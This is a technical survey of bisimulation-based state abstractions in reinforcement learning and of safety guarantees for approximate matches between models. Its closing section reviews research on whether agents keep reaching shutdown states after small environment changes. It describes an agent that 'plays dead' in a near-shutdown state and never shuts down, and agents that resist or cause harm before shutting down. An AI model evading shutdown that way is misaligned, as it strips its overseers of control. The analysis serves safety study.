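Carles Gelada and colleagues introduced DeepMDP in 2019. It trains the encoder, φ, together with a model R̂ that predicts the reward and a model P̂ that predicts the next code. For an image x, action a, reward r and next image x′, the two losses are:

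- Reward loss: (R̂(φ(x), a) − r)²
- Transition loss: −log P̂(φ(x′) | φ(x), a)

If both models are exactly right for every image and action, images with the same code have equal expected rewards and the same distribution over next codes. Grouping images by code therefore gives a bisimulation. But the models can also be exactly right when every image has its own code, so these losses don't force the encoder to discard the background.

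DeepMDP still aims for an exact match but penalises small departures from it only slightly, so it tolerates noise. However, because the loss is an average over recorded transitions, it can be very small even if the predictions are badly wrong for a few rare images, which may be the dangerous ones.

### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which Amy Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, trains the distances between codes directly. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, write its loss as the average over pairs of recorded states s and t of

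½ [ ‖φ(s) − φ(t)‖₁ − |r_s − r_t| − γ W₂(P̂(· | φ(s)), P̂(· | φ(t))) ]²

The terms inside the brackets are:

- ‖φ(s) − φ(t)‖₁, the current distance between the two codes, which adds up the absolute differences between their entries.
- |r_s − r_t|, the difference between the two rewards.
- γW₂, the discounted transport distance between the predicted distributions of the next codes.

For example, suppose two codes are 0.6 apart, the rewards differ by 0.1 and the predicted next codes are 0.5 apart. With γ = 0.9, the target distance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so training moves the codes slightly closer together. If the loss were zero for every pair, the distances would satisfy an equation much like the on-policy metric's.

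DBC predicts a normal distribution for the next code, so it can compute W₂ without solving a transport problem. When the entries of the code are independent, W₂ between two such distributions is √(‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖σ₁ − σ₂‖²), where μ₁ and μ₂ are their mean vectors and σ₁ and σ₂ are their vectors of standard deviations.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong point out that DBC uses W₂ where the theory uses the Kantorovich distance, uses different distances between codes inside and outside W₂, and replaces the true dynamics with a learned model. The proofs that a unique metric exists don't cover these changes. DBC's convergence theorem also assumes that the policy keeps improving, but the policy depends on the encoder, so a bad encoder can stop it from improving.

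Amy Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on simulated robots with natural videos playing behind them, using different videos for training and testing. Luo and colleagues later found that the greyscale videos common in such tests make the tasks only slightly harder than a plain background, even for methods not designed to handle distraction. The Distracting Control Suite is a harder benchmark that also varies the colours and camera angle. Freed and colleagues measured an average score of 68 out of 1,000 for DBC over six tasks on this benchmark, with task scores ranging from 10 to 119.

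### MICo: sampling without transport

MICo, also from 2021, avoids the transport problem in another way. It draws one successor of s and one successor of t independently and uses the distance between them. Averaged over many draws, this gives

d(s, t) = |r_s − r_t| + γ × average of d(s′, t′)

where r_s and r_t are average rewards under the current policy. Independent sampling is itself a coupling, though rarely the cheapest one. The MICo distance is therefore never smaller than the on-policy metric, and it still bounds the difference in value between two states.

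The drawback is that a state can have a nonzero distance from itself. In the four-state example with p = 0.5, two independent runs from s end in different absorbing states half the time. With the earlier weights of 0.1 and 0.9, u and v are 1 apart, so s is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 from itself. It is also 0.45 from u, which always earns 0. A planner that merges only states at distance zero would not merge s with an exact copy of s.

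MICo stores this self-distance in the lengths of the codes and uses the angle between codes to represent how two states differ. The self-distance is zero when both the environment and the policy are deterministic. Otherwise, distance zero is no longer equivalent to bisimilarity, so MICo is better described as a different measure that also bounds differences in value than as a relaxation of bisimulation.

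### Codes that collapse or explode

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong found two ways in which learned distances can fail. If rewards are sparse, meaning that most states earn nothing, the codes can collapse to a single point. For deterministic transitions, they proved that the average on-policy distance between two states drawn at random from the policy's long-run behaviour is

c_R / (1 − c_T) × the average difference in reward

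If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the metric gives the reward difference a weight of 1 and the distance between next-state distributions a weight of 0.9, the largest possible distance is 10. If 1% of the states earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the average distance is only about 0.2. If the agent hasn't yet found any reward, every distance is zero, and an encoder that gives every image the same code matches these distances exactly. The agent then can't tell situations apart well enough to find the reward.

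The distances between codes can also grow without bound, because the learned model may predict next codes outside the range of real states' codes. If its predictions are always 1.2 times as far apart as the current codes and the discount factor is 0.9, each round of matching multiplies the distances by at least 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. After 100 rounds, they have grown more than 2,000-fold.

The remedy for explosion is to keep all codes, real and predicted, inside a ball whose diameter is the largest distance the theory allows. To prevent collapse, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong gave the agent extra reward for reaching states that its model predicted badly. They also trained the encoder so that another network could infer the agent's action from two successive codes.

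They tested these changes on a pole-balancing task in which the range of angles that earned a reward was 1% of its usual size. In some settings they added noise variables, up to twice as many as the real ones. Across 10 training runs per setting, DBC struggled with and without noise. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard method that learns no distances, solved the task without noise but failed with a lot of it. DBC with both the constraint and the extra reward solved both versions. In an image-based task with sparse rewards and background videos, the original DBC made no progress, but the repaired version learned.

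Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also proved a guarantee that allows for learning errors. If states whose codes are within 2ε of each other are merged, the error in a state's value under the policy is at most

[ 2ε + E_φ + 2c_R E_r / (1 − c_T) + 2c_T E_P / (1 − c_T) ] / (c_R(1 − γ))

Here E_φ is the error in the learned distances, E_r the error in the rewards and E_P the error in the transition model. With γ = c_T = 0.9 and c_R = 0.1, the bound multiplies E_P by 1,800. Since no value exceeds 10, the bound is useless once E_P passes 0.0056, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each error is also a maximum over all states, which nobody can measure for images, and the theorem assumes the Kantorovich distance instead of DBC's W₂. The theorem therefore can't certify a trained network, although it does give a theoretical guarantee under function approximation.

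Their paper warns that removing information that looks irrelevant may lead to unsafe decisions in situations the agent has never encountered.

### Fixed datasets with missing transitions

Bisimulation methods did poorly in offline learning, where an agent has only a fixed dataset and can't collect more data. In *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zang, Li and colleagues (2023) traced part of the problem to transitions missing from the dataset.

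Suppose the data contain one transition from s to s′ and one from t to t′, both with reward 0, but nothing about what happens after s′ or t′. With γ = 0.9, a network that puts s and t at distance 0.9 and s′ and t′ at distance 1 has zero loss, because 0.9 = 0 + 0.9 × 1. But if all later rewards are also 0, the true distance between s and t is 0.

The opposite mistake is worse for safety. The network can assign distance zero to both pairs, again with no loss, even if s′ leads to a crash and t′ doesn't. Low loss on the recorded pairs is therefore not evidence that merging the states in each pair is safe.

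Zang and colleagues changed the training loss to penalise underestimated distances more than overestimated ones. In the limit, for deterministic problems, the learned distance becomes the largest difference between any recorded action in one state and any recorded action in the other. This restores some of the pessimism that on-policy bisimulation had removed. It also compares different actions, whereas the original metric compares only matching ones. The change makes training less dependent on state pairs outside the data, but the learned distance can't account for a crash that nobody recorded.

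They also rescaled the rewards. SimSR, a 2022 successor to MICo, measures distance by the cosine of the angle between codes, and they treat this distance as at most 1. With γ = 0.99 and unscaled rewards between 0 and 1, the target distances can reach 100. Multiplying the reward differences by 1 − γ = 0.01 lowers that maximum to 1.

Zang and colleagues trained encoders on recordings of simulated robots, froze the encoders, and trained policies on their outputs. Without rescaling, SimSR nearly failed on all 12 datasets of positions and speeds. On eight image datasets, the two changes raised SimSR's total score from 3,507 to 4,043, compared with 3,571 for the best of four other methods. The new loss alone raised MICo's total from 2,715 to 3,253. Each image result is an average of only three training runs.

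### Does the distance itself help?

Most of these methods combine a distance loss with other losses, so a high score doesn't show which part produced it. Luo and colleagues compared five distance-learning methods with SAC and DeepMDP on 20 tasks with numerical inputs and 14 with images. They also varied the noise, which gave 370 combinations of task and noise setting.

They also measured how well each encoder ignores noise. Let Pos be the average distance between the codes of two observations that share a task state but differ in noise, and Neg the average distance between the codes of two random observations. The denoising factor is (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos). For example, it is 0.5 if Pos is 1 and Neg is 3. A perfect encoder scores 1.

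DBC did worst overall. SimSR did best on most numerical tasks and a method called RAP on most image tasks, but SAC and DeepMDP were strong competitors. Adding layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the entries of each code, often mattered more than the choice of distance. These are scores on four of the numerical tasks:

| Task | DeepMDP | DeepMDP, normalised | DBC | DBC, normalised | SimSR |
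|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger turn (easy) | 327 | 955 | 202 | 194 | 927 |
| Walker run | 348 | 776 | 24 | 343 | 761 |
| Quadruped run | 381 | 891 | 220 | 291 | 847 |
| Hopper hop | 31 | 195 | 0 | 6 | 234 |

With normalisation, the 2019 method roughly matched the best distance-learning method. Luo and colleagues then trained separate encoders on the distance loss alone, to isolate the effect of the distances. These encoders removed some noise, but less than encoders trained only to predict their own next encoding. Adding a distance loss to that prediction loss generally did not improve the results.

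One theoretical explanation is that these methods use distances that don't always ignore background noise. The original bisimulation metric ignores it completely, which made the metric attractive for images, but it is too hard to approximate. All five methods therefore use less strict distances, either on-policy ones or MICo's. An on-policy distance ignores the noise only if the policy does, and a policy in training may well react to the background.

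### Learning the weights

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to improve the distance itself. In their example, the policy earns 0 or 1 with equal probability in each of two states. The on-policy distance between the states is zero, although the agent must take a different action in each to earn 1.

The revised distance takes the difference in reward for each pair of actions before averaging, which gives a reward difference of 0.5 between the two states instead of 0. But the same formula also gives 0.5 between either state and itself, so we still can't use the definition to tell which states are safe to merge.

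The weight on future differences, c, is now learned during training, and the reward difference gets weight 1 − c. The proof of convergence assumes that c settles or changes very little at each step, which it did in all nine tasks examined. However, a changing weight weakens the link between the distance and value. Under Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's general bound, setting c = 0.5 when γ = 0.99 adds as much as 196 to the possible difference in value between two states, even though no value exceeds 100.

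The scores still improved. MICo and SimSR were each added to DrQ-v2 and tested on nine image-based tasks. In their original form, each did worse than DrQ-v2 alone on seven of the tasks. With the revised distance, MICo beat DrQ-v2 on eight and SimSR beat it on all nine. On a reaching task, SimSR's score rose from 95 to 857, while DrQ-v2 scored 572. Zhang and colleagues used three training runs per task and took the DrQ-v2 scores from an earlier paper.

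### Refining a grouping when it becomes the bottleneck

All these methods leave open how fine an abstraction should be. In June 2026, Rosas proposed starting with a coarse one and refining it during learning. The proposal rests on a bound for the error in the optimal values:

error ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

The learning error is how much one more update would change the abstract problem's values. The abstraction error is the largest expected distance between a state and the states that represent it, where the distance can match actions that have different names.

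Suppose γ = 0.9, the abstraction error is 0.05 and the learning error is 0.5. The bound is then 5.5. When the learning error falls to 0.05, the bound falls to 1. Further learning cannot bring the bound below 0.5, so the method switches to a finer abstraction at that point.

Rosas tested the rule on three small problems. The table shows the effective share of state-action pairs that each abstraction kept. The adaptive figures are from the first checkpoint where the policy was optimal.

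| Problem | State-action pairs | Exact bisimulation | Homomorphism | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms (navigation) | 1,664 | 100% | 95% | 32% |
| Taxi (pick-up and delivery) | 3,006 | 100% | 33% | 16% |
| DoorKey (fetch a key, open a door) | 1,165 | 100% | 20% | 13% |

Exact bisimulation merged no states in any of the experiments. The adaptive method avoids this strictness by accepting a stated error, rather than leaving the error implicit in a training loss. But its bound uses the worst abstraction error over all states, while the algorithm minimises the average error, which controls the worst case only under extra conditions. The experiments were tabular, so they don't show whether the bound would be informative for a neural network. An optimal average return also doesn't show that the abstraction preserves risk.

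### Learning the relation instead of a distance

Other methods try to learn which states belong together without learning distances between them. *Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference* (2020) encoded images as vectors, grouped the vectors into a small number of discrete states and learned a table of transitions between those states. Freed and colleagues' 2026 method, VIBES, keeps the vectors continuous but aims at exact bisimulation between histories, the sequences of images and actions so far.

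VIBES trains a reward model and a transition model that see only the current code and action. It also trains an adversary, a network that predicts the next code from the full history. If the adversary predicts better than the transition model, the current code may have lost something relevant, and training pushes the encoder to restore it. Freed and colleagues proved that, with a perfect adversary, the quantity VIBES maximises equals

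C − Δ − M

where C is a constant, Δ is the information that the history holds about the next code and the reward beyond what the current code holds, and M is the remaining error of the two models. If Δ and M can both reach zero, and the data cover every history and action, the best encoder groups histories into an exact bisimulation.

The encoder that Freed and colleagues use can't bring Δ to zero. It adds a little random noise to every code to limit how much the code can hold, so the full history always contains some information that the code lacks. Only this limit pushes the encoder to drop the background, because a code that kept everything would also satisfy the theorem. Freed and colleagues give no bound on the loss in value when Δ is above zero, and Δ can't be estimated directly.

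These are average scores on the six tasks of the Distracting Control Suite, with new background videos for testing:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 |
| HRSSM (an earlier bisimulation-based method) | 599 |
| VIBES with image reconstruction instead | 417 |
| DreamerV3 (reconstructs images) | 277 |
| DBC | 68 |

Even without the adversary, the method beat every competitor Freed and colleagues compared it with. That fits Luo and colleagues' finding that most of the benefit comes from predicting the next code.

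Freed and colleagues also measured how much background information remained in the codes. In a task where a robot arm lifts a cube in front of one of 88 indoor scenes, they found the five codes most similar to each image's code. These came from the same scene 8% of the time for VIBES and 41% for DreamerV3, compared with about 1% for an encoder that ignored the scene. VIBES removes most of the background, but it still only approximates the exact relation in its theorem.

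### Matching only at the ends of skills

*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (Huang, Freed and Choset, 2026) relaxes bisimulation by comparing histories over whole skills instead of single steps. The agent plans over these skills, which are short policies such as "drive to the next junction" that each run for several steps. Two histories match if they offer the same skills and if every skill gives the same expected total reward and the same discounted probability of ending in each class.

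If a grouping of states passes this test for single skills, it also passes for one skill followed by another, because the starting class determines the probability of each class after the first skill, and that class determines the probability of each class after the second. The largest bisimulation for the combined skills is therefore at least as coarse as the one for the separate skills.

Huang and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with skills of 5 to 20 steps. With 20-step skills, codes carrying about 56 bits predicted the robot's position better (R² of 0.98) than codes carrying 121 bits did with 5-step skills (R² of 0.90). The codes for 20-step skills held less information about joint angles and speeds, which the skills controlled. On six navigation and manipulation tasks, the planner's average success rate was 60%, second to the best of six model-free methods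 at 71%.

They prove a theorem similar to the one for VIBES, that the best possible solution gives an exact bisimulation if the networks can represent the true distribution perfectly. Their encoder also adds fixed noise to its codes, so the same obstacle probably applies.

Matching states only at the ends of skills can also miss hazards along the way, unlike matching at every step. Suppose the skill "cross the yard" takes a robot from either of two gates to the same door with the same reward, but the path from one gate crosses thin ice. The definition compares only rewards and end points, so it can merge the gates even if the model labels the ice as dangerous. A modeller can prevent this by making every skill stop when the robot enters a labelled hazard and by never letting hazardous and safe states share a class.

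## Safety guarantees when the match is only approximate, 2014 to 2026

Two states that match exactly have the same risks and values. Tolerances, distances and learned codes all allow small differences, which can add up to a large difference in risk over a long enough run. How much of the guarantee remains depends largely on whether the distance discounts the future.

### A failure that discounting hides

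Take the reliable machine again and the faulty one, which fails with probability 0.001 per step, and suppose that failure is permanent and costs 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the distance d of about 0.009 between their working states is the solution of

d = 0.9 × (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × d)

because after one step the machines are at distance 1 with probability 0.001 and otherwise still at distance d. Yet the faulty machine fails within 1,000 steps with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63, and it eventually fails with certainty.

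The small distance still limits how much the risk in the discounted return can differ between the two machines. If we run them side by side under the best coupling, the expected gap between their returns is at most d/c_R, which is 0.089 here. That whole gap could fall within the worst fraction τ of runs, so the CVaR at level τ can differ by up to d/(c_R τ), or 1.78 for τ = 0.05. The actual difference nearly reaches this limit, since the CVaR at level 0.05 is about −1.78 for the faulty machine and 0 for the reliable one. When there are several actions and c_T is at least γ, the same bound applies to the best achievable CVaR, because an agent in one state can copy any policy from the other by drawing its imagined next state from the coupling.

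The distance bounds the chance of failure much less tightly. In this example, d is the average of 0.9ᵀ, where T is the step at which the faulty machine fails. If the machine fails within n steps, 0.9ᵀ is at least 0.9ⁿ, so the chance of such a failure is at most d/0.9ⁿ. For 10 steps, this bound is 0.026, while the true chance is 0.01. From 45 steps onwards, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless.

### A distance that ignores time

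Verification researchers often need to know whether a system will ever fail, so they also use a distance without discounting. For a labelled Markov chain, it is the smallest solution of

- δ(s, t) = 1 if s and t have different labels
- δ(s, t) = min over couplings λ of Σ λ(x, y) δ(x, y) otherwise

It matters that we take the smallest solution, because the equation can have many. For two machines that both work forever, it reduces to δ = δ, which any number satisfies. The smallest solution is 0, as it should be for bisimilar states.

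This distance is also the smallest probability, over all ways of coupling the two runs, that they are ever in states with different labels at the same time. In the four-state example, suppose u and v have different labels, s and t share one, and s and t move to u with probabilities 0.5 and 0.501. The best coupling sends both runs to the same state with probability 0.999, so the distance between s and t is 0.001. The working states of the two machines are at distance 1, because the faulty machine is certain to fail and the reliable one never does.

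If δ(s, t) = 0.001, some coupling makes the two runs produce identical labels forever with probability 0.999. The probability of any event that the labels determine therefore differs by at most 0.001 between s and t. Such events include a failure at any future time and two failures without a repair in between. Of the approximate guarantees, this is the closest to the one that exact bisimulation gives about hazards. But a tiny error in the model can change δ from 0 to 1.

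### Why one distance jumps and the other does not

If the faulty machine fails with probability ε at each step, its discounted distance from the reliable one is

γε / (1 − γ + γε)

| Discount factor | ε = 0 | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| 0.999 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.50 |
| 0.9999 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

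For any fixed discount factor below 1, the distance shrinks smoothly to zero as ε approaches zero. Without discounting, the distance is 1 for every positive ε and 0 when ε is 0. This is consistent with the earlier stability bound, which applies only to discounted metrics.

Discounting by 0.9 has the same effect as ending the run with probability 0.1 at each step. Such a run lasts ten steps on average, so a rare failure is unlikely to occur before it ends. The discounted metric is stable because it gives almost no weight to the distant future, where the two machines differ most.

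Jaeger, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Continuity Properties of Distances for Markov Processes*, drew attention to these jumps with an example that adds no new transitions. They compared endless tosses of a fair coin with those of a slightly biased one, whose chance of tails was 0.501 as in the earlier game. If some coupling made the two sequences agree forever with positive probability, the long-run share of tails in those runs would have to be both 0.5 and 0.501. So under every coupling the sequences eventually differ with probability 1, and the undiscounted distance is 1 however small the bias.

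### Two aims that conflict

Jaeger and colleagues wanted a distance that shrinks to zero as a model's parameters approach those of the true process. They also wanted a small distance to guarantee a small error in the properties that an analyst calculates from the model.

A distance that is always zero meets the first aim, and one that puts any two different models at the maximum distance meets the second, but it is hard to meet both, as the coins show. The long-run share of tails exceeds one half with probability 0 for the fair coin and 1 for the biased coin, however small the bias. If a small distance guaranteed similar probabilities for every long-run property, the distance between the coins could not shrink to zero with the bias. None of the natural distances that Jaeger and colleagues examined fully met both aims, and they proved an impossibility result that partly explains why.

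Some of their candidates compare only the probabilities of label sequences. One measures how much evidence each new label gives, on average, for telling two processes apart. For a fair coin and one with a 0.501 chance of tails, this is about 0.000002 per toss, and it shrinks smoothly to zero with the bias. But it also gives distance zero to some pairs of processes that differ only in the probability of an early event, such as an accident. Banse, Abate and Jungers (2025) show that a newer measure, the Cantor-Kantorovich distance, is a discounted sum of differences between label sequences of each finite length. It therefore also gives little weight to late failures.

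Jaeger and colleagues point out that a measure of approximation need not be symmetric. Suppose a real system never violates a safety requirement, but its model violates it with probability 0.00001. The model slightly overstates the risk, so an engineer can use it safely. If the two probabilities were swapped, the model would omit a real danger.

A tiny change in the model can make the undiscounted distance jump up but never down. As estimates of the transition probabilities improve, the estimated distance therefore can't remain far below the true one. But the amount of data needed depends on the true probabilities, which are unknown. With the faulty machine, the estimated distance is 0 until the analyst records a failure and 1 afterwards. The chance of recording no failure is 37% after 1,000 steps and about 0.005% after 10,000.

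### Merges that survive small errors

In 2025, Fatmi and colleagues defined two bisimilar states as robustly bisimilar if their runs can be coupled to meet with probability 1. These are the bisimilar pairs whose undiscounted distance doesn't jump.

For example, suppose two people each toss a coin until it lands on tails, then stop in the same final state. If both coins are fair, we can couple the tosses so that both people stop together, so the starting states are robustly bisimilar. If one coin's chance of tails rises to 0.5 + ε, the distance between the starting states becomes ε/(0.5 + ε), or about 0.002 when ε = 0.001. If the tossing never ends, no such coupling exists, because the two runs never reach a common state.

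The proof that robust bisimilarity prevents jumps follows the coupled runs until they meet. They meet with probability 1, so for some k they meet within k steps with probability at least 0.999. Only finitely many paths have at most k steps, so a small enough change in the model lowers this probability by at most 0.001. Once the runs meet, they can move together forever, whatever the transition probabilities are. The probability that their labels ever differ is therefore at most 0.002. The same argument works with probabilities closer to 1 and errors closer to 0, so the distance shrinks to zero as the change in the model does.

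Fatmi and colleagues find the robustly bisimilar states by starting with all bisimilar pairs. They repeatedly discard pairs that cannot reach a common state through the remaining pairs, and then split further to restore a proper bisimulation. The worst-case running time grows with the sixth power of the number of states.

### Why the condition is also necessary

In 2026, Fatmi and colleagues proved that all other bisimilar pairs can jump, which settled a question from their 2025 paper. If s and t are bisimilar but no coupling makes their runs meet with certainty, then any coupling that keeps their labels equal must sometimes trap the runs among pairs of states that are bisimilar but different.

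The proof exploits these trapped runs by perturbing the model. It numbers the states 1, 2, 3 and so on, and in state i it moves probability iε from an existing successor to a state with a different label, using the same two labels for bisimilar states. Because the amount depends on the state, two bisimilar states i and j now differ by at least ε in their probability of moving to a state with one of these labels. Every coupling therefore produces a mismatch with probability at least ε at each step.

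The trapped runs can also escape without a mismatch, but with probability at most a fixed multiple of ε at each step. So at least a fixed share of the trapped runs end in a mismatch, however small ε is. The distance between s and t stays above some positive number as ε shrinks to zero, although it is 0 when ε is exactly 0.

### Pairs that are close but not bisimilar

An analyst may also want to merge states at a small positive distance, which can jump too. Suppose g and h are separate working states that never fail, f is a failed state that nothing leaves, and x, y and z are three working states from which a run starts:

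| Starting state | Moves to f | Otherwise moves to |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.10 | g |
| y | 0.15 | h |
| z | 0.15 | g |

Since g and h are bisimilar, x is at distance 0.05 from both y and z. Now suppose h in fact has a tiny probability of failing at each step. A run from y is then certain to fail eventually, so the distance between x and y rises to 0.9, while the distance between x and z remains 0.05. If g had the hidden fault instead, runs from x and z could enter g together and fail together, so their distance would still be close to 0.05.

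Fatmi and colleagues proved that, under any coupling, the probability that runs from s and t ever meet in a common state is at most 1 − δ(s, t). They also proved that the distance is continuous exactly when some coupling reaches this limit, so that, with probability 1, the runs end in either a mismatch or a meeting. Runs from x and z can meet with probability 0.95, which is the limit. Runs from x and y meet only in f, with probability 0.1.

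A model checker can save time by calculating a probability for x and reusing it for nearby states. With an allowed error of 0.1, it can reuse the value for both y and z if the model is exact. If the model is an estimate, only z is a reasonable choice.

An algorithm can test every pair in polynomial time. It starts with a list of pairs that are bisimilar but not robustly so, such as g and h. It then adds any pair with equal labels and positive distance for which every coupling that minimizes expected distance puts some probability on a listed pair, and repeats this until there are no more pairs to add. The distance is continuous for all unlisted pairs. To check a pair (s, t), the algorithm treats probability as a flow from the successors of s to those of t, and calculates whether the full flow can pass through only unlisted pairs with expected distance δ(s, t). In the example, x and y join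 the list because every coupling that minimizes expected distance puts probability 0.85 on the pair g and h.

### How often the distance is continuous

Fatmi and colleagues added the test to PRISM and ran it on standard benchmarks and randomised algorithms. These are some of the results for models with at least one discontinuous pair:

| Model | States | Continuous pairs | Continuous, with distance below 1 | Time for distances | Time for continuity test |
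|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brp, property p1 | 89 | 34.6% | 6.5% | 17.3 s | 16.2 s |
| brp, property p1 | 143 | 22.9% | 4.2% | 156.3 s | 252.9 s |
| brp, property p4 | 173 | 8.3% | 1.7% | 21.5 s | 18.2 s |
| crowds | 77 | 16.7% | 4.9% | 126.9 s | 8.5 s |
| oscillators | 57 | 94.6% | 82.2% | 5.1 s | 0.002 s |

Both percentages are shares of all pairs, including those at distance 1. A pair at distance 1 is always continuous, because its distance can't rise further and never drops suddenly. These pairs make the results for brp look better than they are. In the 89-state model, 28.1% of all pairs are at distance 1, and only about 9% of the others are continuous.

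The test usually took no longer than calculating the distances, though it was slower on the two larger models of brp with property p1. In seven other benchmarks for which Fatmi and colleagues report times, every pair was continuous and the test took about a hundredth of a second or less. The main obstacle is the distance calculation, which limited the brp models to fewer than 200 states. An analyst who wants to merge only bisimilar states doesn't need the distances and can use the 2025 algorithm, which handles much larger models.

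A discontinuous pair may be harmless, because the test allows errors that add transitions, including some that engineers may know to be impossible. If a machine physically can't fail, for example, engineers needn't worry about an unrecorded failure probability. Fatmi and colleagues plan to study errors that leave the set of possible transitions unchanged. The coin example shows that some distances will still jump under such errors.

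### Continuity does not say how small is small enough

Continuity only describes what happens as the error shrinks to zero. Suppose both machines also retire with probability r at each step and enter the same retired state. If neither can fail, their working states are robustly bisimilar for any positive r. If one of them actually fails with probability ε per step, the distance is

ε / (r + ε)

With ε = 0.001, the chance of failure is about 0.01 if r = 0.1, but 0.91 if r = 0.0001. The second pair passes the continuity test, yet merging its working states would hide a 91% chance of failure. Fatmi and colleagues leave bounding the increase in distance for a given error to future work, but an analyst can recalculate the distance for plausible errors. A designer can also make the merge safer by making both machines restart often from a common state, so that small differences have less time to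 accumulate.

### Guarantees for a fixed number of steps

Many safety requirements cover a limited period, such as a flight or a day's operation. For these, an approximate match can give a useful guarantee without discounting. *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate, 2016) developed such guarantees for systems with continuous states and tested them on two case studies of smart buildings.

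Some approximate relations allow errors in both the probabilities and the observed outputs. Suppose a simplified model of a heating system stays matched with the real one with probability at least 0.9999 at each step, and their temperatures differ by at most 0.5 degrees while they match. Over 100 steps, the match holds throughout with probability at least 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.99. If the real temperature must stay below 25 degrees, an engineer can design a controller that keeps the model below 24.5. If the model stays below 24.5 degrees for all 100 steps with probability 0.98, the real system stays below 25 with probability at least 0.97.

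A controller designed on the simple model also has to work on the real system. Haesaert and colleagues show how to translate it, using the relation between the two. This resembles copying a policy from a bisimilar state, except that the model and the system can now stop matching.

The guarantee weakens as the period gets longer. With the same error per step, the guaranteed probability that the match holds for 10,000 steps is only 0.37. The number of steps appears in the bound, so the engineer can see this in advance.

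### Checking a learned model

When the transition probabilities are unknown, an analyst can learn a small model and try to measure how closely it matches the original MDP. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* does this by building on DeepMDP. One neural network assigns each state one of a finite number of codes, and another learns the transitions between codes. A model checker can then analyse the resulting MDP, along with a simplified version of the original policy.

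Let L be the average total variation distance between the true distribution of the next code and the one that the model predicts. The average difference between the real and learned systems in the discounted probability of reaching a labelled state, such as a failure, is then at most

γL / (1 − γ)

Suppose the learned model omits the faulty machine's failures but is otherwise correct. L is then about 0.001, and with γ = 0.9 the bound is 0.009, very close to the true discounted probability of failure. But the model predicts that the machine will never fail. With γ = 0.999, the bound rises to 0.999 and no longer rules out failure.

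The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- Under every policy, the process keeps returning to the same set of states. A machine that fails permanently violates this, but a training process that restarts after each failure can satisfy it.
- The rewards lie within a known range.
- States with different labels never share a code. The method ensures this by copying the labels into the code, so the modeller has to know them.

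The analyst also needs to estimate L. A recorded transition shows only one next state, not the whole distribution, so the method uses an upper bound, which is the average of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the code that came next. About 22,000 steps are enough to estimate this average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. However, the average can be large even for a perfect model. If two next codes are equally likely, the average is 0.5, and with γ = 0.9 the limit on the difference in probability is 4.5, although such a difference can never exceed 1. The check is therefore informative only when the next code is almost predictable.

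The average weights each state by how often the policy visits it. For two states with the same code, the bound also includes the factor 1/ξ(s) + 1/ξ(t), where ξ is the share of time the agent spends in each state. With γ = 0.9 and L = 0.0001, the bound is 0.018 if the agent spends 10% of its time in each state, but 1.8 if it spends only 0.1% in each. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rarely visited states, which may include the most dangerous ones.

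### When agents still reach the safe states

The slow failure has a counterpart in research on whether AI agents will accept being shut down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* models shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave. It studies whether an agent that reaches these states in testing will still reach them in a slightly different environment.

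A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the optimum in every state. The theorem applies when every ε-optimal policy reaches the safe states in at most N steps on average, whatever the starting state. There is then a positive number d such that, in any MDP within distance d of the original, every ε/2-optimal policy reaches the safe states in at most N + 1 steps on average. Two MDPs are within distance d if every state in either one is within d of some state in the other under the discounted bisimulation metric.

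A discounted metric can protect an undiscounted property partly because d depends on the original MDP and can be as small as necessary. It also helps that runs reach the safe states in N steps on average, so small errors have little time to accumulate, as when machines are retired often.

The theorem also assumes that the safe states of the new MDP are isolated, meaning every other state is more than √d away from them. For example, if the MDPs are within 0.01 of each other, every unsafe state must be more than 0.1 away from every safe one. Without this assumption, the agent may "play dead". Suppose a new state is almost like shutdown, but lets the agent return to work with probability 0.001 per step and earn a reward of 0.001 while it waits. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, this state is at most 0.01 from real shutdown. If every transition that led to shutdown in the original MDP leads to this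 state in the new one, the agent never shuts down, even though the two MDPs are very close.

The assumption rules out exactly the states that are hard to separate from safe ones using a discounted metric. An analyst therefore has to verify the assumption in the new environment, and knowing that this environment resembles the old one is not enough. Giving shutdown its own label and setting the distance between differently labelled states to 1 would separate shutdown from other states, but only if the modeller can recognise states that imitate it.

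The theorem also requires a policy that is nearly optimal for a reward function the analyst knows, so it doesn't cover an agent that learned a different goal from the intended one. The permitted change d may be too small to be useful. An agent that eventually shuts down may also resist or cause harm first. For example, adding a 0.001 chance of shutdown to every step makes any agent reach the safe states within 1,000 steps on average, without changing what it does until then.
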